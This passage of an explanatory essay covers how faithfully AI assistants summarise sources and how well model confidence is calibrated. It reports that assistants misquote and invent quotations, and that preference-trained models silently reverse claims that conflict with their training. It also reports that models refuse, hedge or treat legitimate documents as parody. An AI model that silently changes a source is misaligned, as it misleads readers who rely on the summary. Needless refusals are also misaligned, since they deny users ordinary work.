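All these scores treat human labels as correct, but some of the labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and used language models to flag doubtful labels. They inspected 344 examples by hand and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small trained detector, from second place to fifth among nine. The true number of bad labels may be higher, because this method cannot find mistakes that the models and the annotators both make.

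Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked at cases where two language models agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and sided with the models in 15 of 21 on one benchmark and 55 of 63 on another. But they could see the models' explanations while they decided, which may have swayed them.

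Annotators may make random mistakes, but they may also be consistently lenient. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Many benchmarks have only one label for each summary, and their users assume that annotators followed this rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead approve summaries that are mostly right.

In a test of this, five language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. A summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three has a lowest score of 0 and an average of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should match the lowest score better than the average. On two benchmarks, the average matched better for all five judges. On HaluEval, one of these two, the most accurate judge's correlations with the labels were 0.47 for the average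 and 0.39 for the lowest score. On the other two benchmarks, the average matched better for three of the five judges, mostly by margins too small to be sure of.

Mistakes by the judges could also explain why the average looks better than the lowest score. If a judge wrongly rejects one sentence, the lowest score drops to 0 while the average barely changes. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was too low to account for the result.

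They also looked for labelling mistakes directly. All five judges found fault with between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. This is a small sample, and some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were leftover website text that an annotator might reasonably have ignored. Even so, annotators who were applying the strict rule carefully would probably not have missed 61 errors. The 2020 labels should be less vulnerable to such mistakes, because Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark individual words in one-sentence summaries.

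A detector may therefore score well on a benchmark with whole-summary labels partly because it accepts errors as readily as the annotators did. A stricter detector that correctly rejected Mr Hale's summary because of the hip operation could score lower.

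## Do current assistants still misreport their sources?

The summarisers that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020 each received one article and wrote one sentence about it. An assistant such as ChatGPT often has to search the web for its own sources, read some of the results and write an answer with links to them. It can choose a bad page, misread a good one or cite a page that does not contain the claim. Tamber and colleagues note that even when models are given documents, they often add details that the documents do not support.

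### News questions put to four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, for example "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers.

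The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant that the cited source did not have. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue (%) | Significant sourcing issue (%) |
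|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Gemini raises the average considerably. Across the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue. The assistants hardly differed on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers and 20% overall.

None of these percentages is a rate of unfaithful answers. An answer failed on sourcing if the cited page did not support it, if it had no links, or if it referred to a source too vaguely for anyone to check, so a correct answer could fail for lacking a link. Most of the answers with missing or uncheckable sources came from Gemini.

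Many of the errors the journalists describe are plainly unfaithful, though. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that those on Canada and Mexico applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT answered that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after Peter Sullivan's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited shows that the new investigation began during his appeal. Like the 2020 summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, these answers take the right people and things from the source but connect them wrongly.

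Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and added two quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere. The altered quotation keeps most of the meaning, but a reader would reasonably take it for her own words.

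Some answers were false because their sources were old. Copilot's answer about bird flu said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The answer was nearly faithful to its source but still false, like a summary that repeats a mistyped age from the original text.

The overall rate also depends on which questions are asked. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

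The judges were not neutral, since they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants used, and the EBU wants tighter rules for AI companies. This hardly affects the examples, most of which anyone can check against the source, but it may have affected how often a journalist called an issue "significant" rather than minor.

### Have the answers improved?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, with 362 answers. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the 237 answers the BBC judged in 2025, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce in samples of this size. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's share of these problems fell the most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

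The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement.

The assistants also declined a smaller share of questions, 0.5% (17 of 3,113) across all the broadcasters compared with 3% in the first BBC round. The EBU treats this as one sign of over-confidence, along with an authoritative tone and long lists of links. Perplexity, for example, attached 19 links to an answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception the user might have picked up from science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

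The assistants answered nearly every question, but a fifth of their answers had serious accuracy problems. This is overconfidence in the everyday sense. The study is not evidence about calibration, because the journalists did not compare the assistants' stated confidence with how often they were right. A low refusal rate is also not bad in itself, since an assistant that declined questions it could answer well would fail its users too.

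All four companies have released newer models since then. In July 2026 the EBU still cited the 2025 results when it called for enforceable rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

### Summaries of a supplied document

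A simpler test is to give the model a document and ask only for a summary. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has published a ranking based on this test since 2023. Every model summarises the same private set of articles, with instructions to use only the article, infer nothing and keep the summary under a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The ranking excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

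Vectara relaunched the ranking in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, came first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading reasoning model Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models can reason at length before they answer, so the result fits Yuan and Zhang's finding that explicit reasoning may make summaries less faithful, though Vectara did not test whether reasoning was the cause.

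These rates are much higher than those in the old ranking because the test changed, not because the models got worse. The leading models' rates had become similar, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual. Models had consistently higher rates on the complex articles and generally higher rates on the longer ones. Vectara also changed the instructions, so the old and new rates are not comparable.

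Length matters partly because a single bad sentence can make a whole summary unfaithful. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Of these hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the errors were scattered at random, about 7% of five-sentence summaries and 26% of twenty-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

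The detector's mistakes also affect the ranking. If it wrongly rejected 3% of faithful summaries, a perfect model would have a measured hallucination rate of 3%, which is almost the current leader's score. Small differences near the top may therefore reflect the detector's errors more than the models' performance. Vectara, which sells the detector, also has a commercial interest in the results.

Tamber and colleagues run a second ranking using FaithJudge, which shows a judge other annotated summaries of the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for selected models, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was the best judge of other models' summaries, had a rate of 12.52% on its own summaries.

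It is tempting to line these numbers up with the 73% to 79% of 2020 and see steady progress. But the tests differ in almost every way:

| Test | What the model wrote | Who judged it | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | One sentence about a supplied BBC article | Trained annotators | Any words that the article did not support |
| EBU | An answer to a news question, from sources it found | Journalists | A significant issue of any of several kinds |
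| Vectara | A longer summary of a supplied article | Vectara's detector | A score below 0.5 for the whole summary |

The 2020 figure is an especially misleading baseline because the BBC's own journalists did about as badly on the same test. Today's models are almost certainly more faithful than the systems of 2020, but we can't tell from these percentages by how much. The two BBC rounds are the closest to a fair comparison over time, but they are only six months apart.

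### When a model changes what the source says

Most of the errors described so far add something the source never mentioned, such as Mr Hale's hip operation. A model can also alter a claim that the source states clearly. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that standard tests miss this because their documents are uncontroversial, so the team wrote controversial ones.

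They made 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. One version agrees with what models have learned in training, and the other contradicts it. For example, one might report that a study had confirmed that handwashing prevents infection, and the other that it had confirmed that handwashing spreads it. (This pair is invented.) The researchers asked models to summarise both and calculated

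gap = % reported faithfully when the claim agrees − % reported faithfully when it conflicts.

If a model reports documents in the same way whatever they claim, the gap is zero. A summary counted as faithful if it gave the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if the model did any of the following:

- weakened the claim, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "alleges"
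- inserted a label such as "debunked" or added a correction
- treated the document as satire or fiction
- refused to summarise it
- reversed the claim without any sign of having done so.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 model versions from eight families and used another language model to sort the summaries. When asked only for a summary, every model reported documents that conflicted with its answer from training less faithfully than other documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully and nearly all of the others. The gaps were close to zero on political and moral questions, where the models had no firm answer from training.

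The researchers present this as the opposite of hallucination, because the model changes information in the source instead of inventing it. By Maynez and colleagues' definition, though, a reversed claim is an intrinsic hallucination. The cause is new. The 2020 systems made such errors by confusing who did what, whereas these models could report the same document correctly when they did not disagree with its claim.

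### The effect of preference training

Zahraei and colleagues could see where the gap grew in two families of open models because the developers had published versions from several stages of post-training. In the larger of the two Tulu 3 models they tested, the gap rose from 4.2 points after instruction tuning to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference alignment. In the smaller OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3.

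On documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims, the large Tulu model was faithful 90.9% of the time before preference training and 36.3% afterwards. The kind of error changed too. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries, which at least hint at a disagreement, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The researchers attribute the gap to preference data that often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer, so training makes such summaries less likely. One of their experiments supports this well: when they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was preferred and repeated that stage of training, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

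Another experiment suggests that safety training is only part of the cause. Removing the safety examples from post-training improved faithfulness on the unsafe and prejudiced documents by 7.5 points, but reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Models also override documents on ordinary facts and mathematics, where no safety rule applies. Even in these runs, preference training was not the only cause, since instruction tuning alone had already produced a gap of 9.7 points.

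Zahraei and colleagues also conclude that better models are less faithful, but the gap they measure doesn't distinguish between refusing to summarise a claim and silently reversing it. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the small model and 26.1 for the large one, and Claude, one of the most capable models in the test, had the largest gap. On the unsafe and prejudiced documents, however, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. The large Tulu model had almost the same overall gap but reversed nearly half of these claims. Readers know to open the document after a refusal but have no reason to after a reversed summary.

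Asking models to reason first often made the problem worse. The large Llama model's gap grew to 40.7 points. Claude often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments, and it reported even the true claims faithfully only 42.4% of the time. It had some reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had made the documents up. But the same habit would give users poor summaries of real studies with surprising findings.

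Results on real text are milder. The team gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When the prompt only asked for a summary, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries counted as unfaithful. Nearly all of these failures were hedges. Silent reversals appeared twice in 4,592 responses. The posts had no true counterparts, so it is unclear how much the models would have hedged on accurate posts.

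### When is it wrong not to repeat a false claim?

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of request. The model should intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach. If someone asks what a document claims about bleach, the model should report the claim and may openly add that it is false.

That seems right, but it does not make every refusal unfaithful. A refusal contains no claims about the source, so it cannot misreport it. An unhelpful refusal can still be a fault, for example when a fact-checker needs summaries of 500 false posts or a doctor needs to know what a patient has been reading. But when a document gives instructions for making a weapon, openly refusing to repeat them may be the best response.

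Hedging is also less serious than the scoring implies. "The post claims that garlic cures flu" accurately reports a post that states this as fact. It misleads only readers who take "claims" to mean that the writer was unsure.

Hiding the change is much harder to defend. Suppose Mr Hale tells the social worker that a herbal tea has cured his diabetes and that he has stopped taking his tablets. A model that has learned that tea does not cure diabetes might write that he manages his diabetes with tablets. The nurse who reads this would not learn that he has stopped taking them, which is what she most needs to know. A refusal would at least send her back to the note. The best summary would report both claims as Mr Hale's and separately warn that stopping the tablets could be dangerous.

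Developers cannot rely on simply telling a model to be faithful. When Zahraei and colleagues did this explicitly, ten of the fifteen models they tested improved and five got worse. Gemma 3 12B, one of the five, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by prohibiting any added knowledge, opinion or judgement, and the model's faithfulness on unsafe and prejudiced documents fell by 26.3 points. Asking for the source's claim first and any disagreement separately would probably work better.

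### Medical and scientific summaries

Accuracy matters more in summaries of clinical trials than in summaries of news, because doctors, patients and insurers may all act on them. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 completed trials for each audience, producing 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

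One person then scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six points. The average was 2.73 for statistical claims and 2.29 for the accuracy of figures and results, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. A sample this small, with a single scorer, cannot give a reliable error rate. Still, the low score suggests that telling a model to use only the source may not be enough to prevent unsupported claims.

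Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment program, and its scores barely correlated with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). He attributes this to invented claims that may be plausible and contradict nothing in the record. But such claims should still fail an entailment test, so his method may be the larger cause. Williams compared each sentence with the whole trial record, which Laban and colleagues had found unreliable, and averaged the results, which can hide one bad sentence.

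This makes his proposed remedy hard to judge. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is statistically significant but tiny, and the entailment score could not detect the most common fault.

Summaries can also overstate how broadly a finding applies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models gave broader conclusions than those in the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older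 ones.

These errors are easy to miss because they can consist of just a changed tense and a dropped phrase. Suppose a paper reports that a drug "reduced pain in 120 adults under 50", and the summary reads "the drug reduces pain". The summary contains no invented name, number or diagnosis, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to an 81-year-old would not learn from it that everyone in the trial was under 50.

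## When does a network's confidence match its accuracy?

The care service in the invented example knew that 95% was too high because it had checked several hundred earlier summaries. Measuring calibration requires a similar record of a model's answers, its confidence in each one, and whether each was right.

It is hard to judge a whole summary as simply right or wrong, so much of the basic research used image classifiers instead. For each photograph, a classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "frog" and "lorry". Its answer is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

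### Measuring the gap

To check whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers group answers with similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They cannot check every confidence level directly, because a classifier may give 10,000 photographs 10,000 slightly different confidences, and a single answer at 0.8137 can only be right or wrong.

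A reliability diagram plots this comparison. Confidence increases along the bottom and accuracy up the side, so a calibrated model's groups lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident on groups below the diagonal and underconfident on groups above it. The diagram does not show how many answers each group contains, so a point far from the line may represent a few answers or thousands.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by weighting each group's gap by its size:

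ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where the sum runs over the groups, *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, which many papers would write as 9%. When one badly calibrated group could do serious harm, researchers may also report the largest single gap, called the maximum calibration error, which is 0.15 here.

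### A perfect score can be useless

This model got 69 of its 100 answers right. If it had given a confidence of 69% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but a reader couldn't have used the confidence to tell which answers were more likely to be right. The original figures separated a group that was right 75% of the time from one that was right 60% of the time.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a Vision Transformer, a Transformer that works on images. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, and replaced every confidence with the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 photographs they had set aside. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% from temperature scaling, the standard correction described below. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because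 the answers had not changed. Many papers report only accuracy and ECE, which would make this worthless method look like the best one available.

Chidambaram and Ge advise researchers to report a "proper" score as well, meaning one whose expected value is best when the probabilities are the true ones. One example is the log loss, the average of the same penalty that language models incur in training. With the constant confidence it was 1.45, compared with 0.57 after temperature scaling. Another is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The Brier score separates the two calibrated versions of the invented model:

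| Confidences given | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as before | 0.09 | 0.222 |
| 69% for every answer | 0 | 0.214 |
| 75% and 60%, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.209 |

### How the choice of groups affects the score

If the invented model had got 33 of its 40 less confident answers right, instead of 24, it would be underconfident by 22.5 points on those answers and still overconfident by 15 points on the other 60, for an ECE of 0.18. But if all 100 answers were put into one group, the ECE would be zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 78%.

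Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that averaging within groups can hide calibration error but never add to it. One ImageNet classifier's error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed it was at least twice that.

Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are all very close to 80% and each answer has its own group, every right answer has a gap of about 0.2 and every wrong one a gap of about 0.8. The ECE is then about 0.32 when it should be zero. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that this upward bias tends to be smaller for more accurate models. In one family of classifiers, the more accurate models had lower ECEs with some numbers of groups and higher ECEs with others, so the number of groups could change which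 models appeared better calibrated.

Equal-width groups suit modern networks especially poorly because most of their answers fall into the top one or two groups. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the chat model GPT-5.2's stated confidences clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE on a standard knowledge test differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 groups and 20. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of answers, which gave more stable rankings of methods. They also object that ECE covers only the top answer, when a doctor may care just as much about the probability of the second most likely disease.

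No choice of groups solves the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE for every possible model and dataset, however many answers it uses. Their alternative does without groups:

1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. Subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 or 0).
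3. Multiply each result by the next one in the list, and average the products.

If the model is calibrated, the positive and negative products cancel out. If it is overconfident by 15 points, neighbouring results both average −0.15, so their product averages about 0.02, the square of the gap. The method can still miss errors that switch rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence, but Chatterjee and Barber argue that this is unusual in practice.

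A one-percentage-point difference in ECE between two papers may therefore mean very little, but the gap that drew attention to the subject in 2017 was much larger.

### Why did networks become overconfident?

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, so Guo and colleagues had reason to expect good calibration. To see what had changed, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. Both classified small colour photographs from two collections, CIFAR-10 with ten labels and CIFAR-100 with a hundred.

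| Photographs | Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 55.1 | 4.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 72.2 | 16.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 84.4 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 93.8 | 4.60 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy. The ResNet was right 72% of the time, and its average confidence was about 89% if nearly all of its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) came from overconfidence. The contrast between the two networks was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet made few mistakes. Most of the other networks had ECEs between 4% and 10%, including some that classified news articles and film reviews instead of images.

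The team then varied one feature of a network at a time:

- **Depth.** ResNets with more layers had higher ECEs.
- **Width.** So did ResNets with more filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network to make deep networks easier to train. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse.
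- **Weight decay.** This is a training penalty that keeps the numbers inside the network small, and by 2017 developers were using much less of it. Increasing it kept improving calibration well past the point at which accuracy was best.

Guo and colleagues suggested how overconfidence could arise, though they did not claim that these features directly caused it. Like language models, these classifiers are trained with a penalty that shrinks as the correct label's probability rises. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 already has the right answer, but raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.11 to 0.01. Once a large network labels nearly all of its training photographs correctly, it can therefore keep reducing the penalty just by becoming more confident.

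This extra confidence carries over to new photographs, including ones the network gets wrong. If the correct label's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01 on one of these, the log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Guo and colleagues saw this effect while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log loss on the test photographs got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who looked only at the error rate would not have noticed that the network's probabilities were getting worse.

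*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) supported this explanation by following a Vision Transformer as it trained on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. Early on, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, even though it got more than 20% of them wrong. By the end, it labelled its training images almost perfectly and was nearly certain of most of its answers. Its ECE on new images had risen almost to its error rate, as expected when a network is nearly always certain.

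When they instead trained a network on fresh images throughout, its ECE on new images stayed at or below about 0.05. Across their experiments, the difference between a network's training and test error was a rough upper limit on its calibration error. This suggests that size matters mainly because a large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly. Such close fitting may not fully explain overconfidence, since *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple models with few adjustable numbers are overconfident.

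### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is very simple. A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion:

probability of label *k* = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) ÷ Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ₖ is the logit for label *k* and the sum runs over all the labels. With three labels, the effect might be:

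| Label | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Neither changes the order of the labels, so the classifier's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

After training, developers choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on. The search takes a fraction of a second. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the chosen temperature reduced ECE on the test photographs from 16.53% to 1.26%, while the error rate remained 27.83%.

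More flexible corrections did worse. Histogram binning replaces probabilities with the frequencies observed in each group of validation examples. It reduced the ECE to 2.66% but changed some answers, which raised the error rate to 34.78%. Matrix scaling can adjust each logit using all the others, so with 100 labels it has more than 10,000 numbers to fit. With only 5,000 validation photographs, it overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

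A single temperature was enough because these networks were overconfident in much the same way throughout. Clarté and colleagues found that an even cruder rule worked about as well. They chose the temperature that made average confidence equal average accuracy on the validation set. For one network on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 7.9% to 2.5% with this rule and to 3.0% with the standard method. Matching the averages does not guarantee calibration, as the invented model with 78% confidence and 78% accuracy shows, but it works when nearly all the error is in one direction. In all eight of their tests, the standard method gave a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence.

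*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities more evenly spread. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction, meaning one that just multiplies and adds logits, that never changes the chosen answer. Mattei and Loureiro still regard it as an open question why a single temperature works so well, because the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in simple cases.

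They also warn about small validation sets, where a network may happen to get every example right. The log loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which would make the network completely certain of everything. A developer can prevent this by ruling out temperatures below 1, but then the method cannot correct an underconfident network.

Language models have a temperature setting too, but people mostly use it to control how varied the text is, not to calibrate answers. Mattei and Loureiro show that because the setting is applied separately at each word, a higher temperature can make the whole text less varied. In their toy model, one of two possible first words leaves the second word open, while the other almost determines it. Over part of the temperature range, raising the temperature makes the more restrictive first word more common, which reduces the overall variety.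 They have not shown that this matters in real language models.

### Are larger and more accurate networks always worse calibrated?

Minderer and colleagues tested whether calibration gets worse as networks improve, as the 2017 results seemed to imply. They compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including several much newer designs. Some of the most accurate, such as the Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling.

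Model size still had a small effect on calibration. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On badly distorted photographs, larger models were usually better calibrated. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million photographs or 300 million.

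Later results make it harder to believe that architecture is the main influence on calibration, as Minderer and colleagues suspected. They had noticed that the best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors found in LeNet and ResNet. But in *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured an ECE of 0.038 for a Vision Transformer, while Chidambaram and Ge found an ECE of 0.094 for one of the same basic design. Differences in training probably explain much of that gap.

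Hekler and colleagues also found that three recent networks were underconfident, whereas earlier ones had been overconfident. One of the three, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs but had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. The team did not establish why the networks were underconfident, but suggested that heavy pretraining and techniques that discourage overfitting might contribute. The 2017 study's finding was therefore correct for the networks of its time but does not apply to all large or accurate networks.

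Accuracy can also matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets when a model could decline to answer at a fixed cost, as when a hospital sends difficult scans to a doctor. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the other, but its expected calibration error was 0.9 points higher. The more accurate model cost less overall unless the models declined more than 70% of the cases. The result might differ if the calibration gap were as large as the 2017 ResNet's.

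### When new data differ from the validation data

Temperature scaling assumes that the examples a network receives in use resemble those in the validation set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with 16 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. A temperature chosen on clean photographs gave a low ECE when the distortion was mild, but the ECE rose markedly as the distortion got stronger. It rose less when they averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Averaging takes much more computation than temperature scaling, since the developer has to train and run all five.

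Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised the ECE of EVA, one of the recent underconfident designs, by 0.034 on the most distorted photographs. This is likely because the correction had raised EVA's confidence to match its accuracy on clean photographs, and distortion then reduced the accuracy. Without the correction, EVA's underconfidence would have offset some of that drop.

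The validation labels can also be misleading, because developers usually fit the temperature to one "correct" label for each example, even where people disagree about the answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the corrected probabilities with the range of labels that human annotators gave. A gap remained in all nine setups tested, and the gap was roughly thirty times larger for language than for images. The largest language model tested had only 340 million adjustable numbers, so the gap may be a different size in today's much larger models.

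Results from everyday photographs may not apply to specialist images. On four sets of medical images, including skin images, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound scans, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than Transformers, regardless of generation. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but helped less on the other three sets. A hospital would therefore need to measure calibration on its own images, and again if it changed its scanner or began to see different patients.

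## Do chat models know, and say, when they are likely to be wrong?

An image classifier gives each label one probability, but a chat model splits an answer's probability among different wordings. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It would then name Paris at least 80% of the time, although no single wording had a probability above 0.5. A single wording's probability understates the answer's probability even more when answers are long, because multiplying the probabilities of many words gives a tiny number even when the answer is certain.

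The care service's model printed 95% under its summary of Mr Hale's note. There are four common ways to read a language model's confidence, and they can give very different figures:

| Reading | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the next token, such as "B" in a multiple-choice test | Only useful when one token settles the answer |
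| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count the answers with the same meaning | Needs many runs |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a word such as "high" | The figure is just more generated text |
| Unprompted hedging | Look for phrases such as "I think" in an ordinary answer | Most answers contain none |

Researchers often call the third reading verbalised confidence.

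### What pretraining gets right

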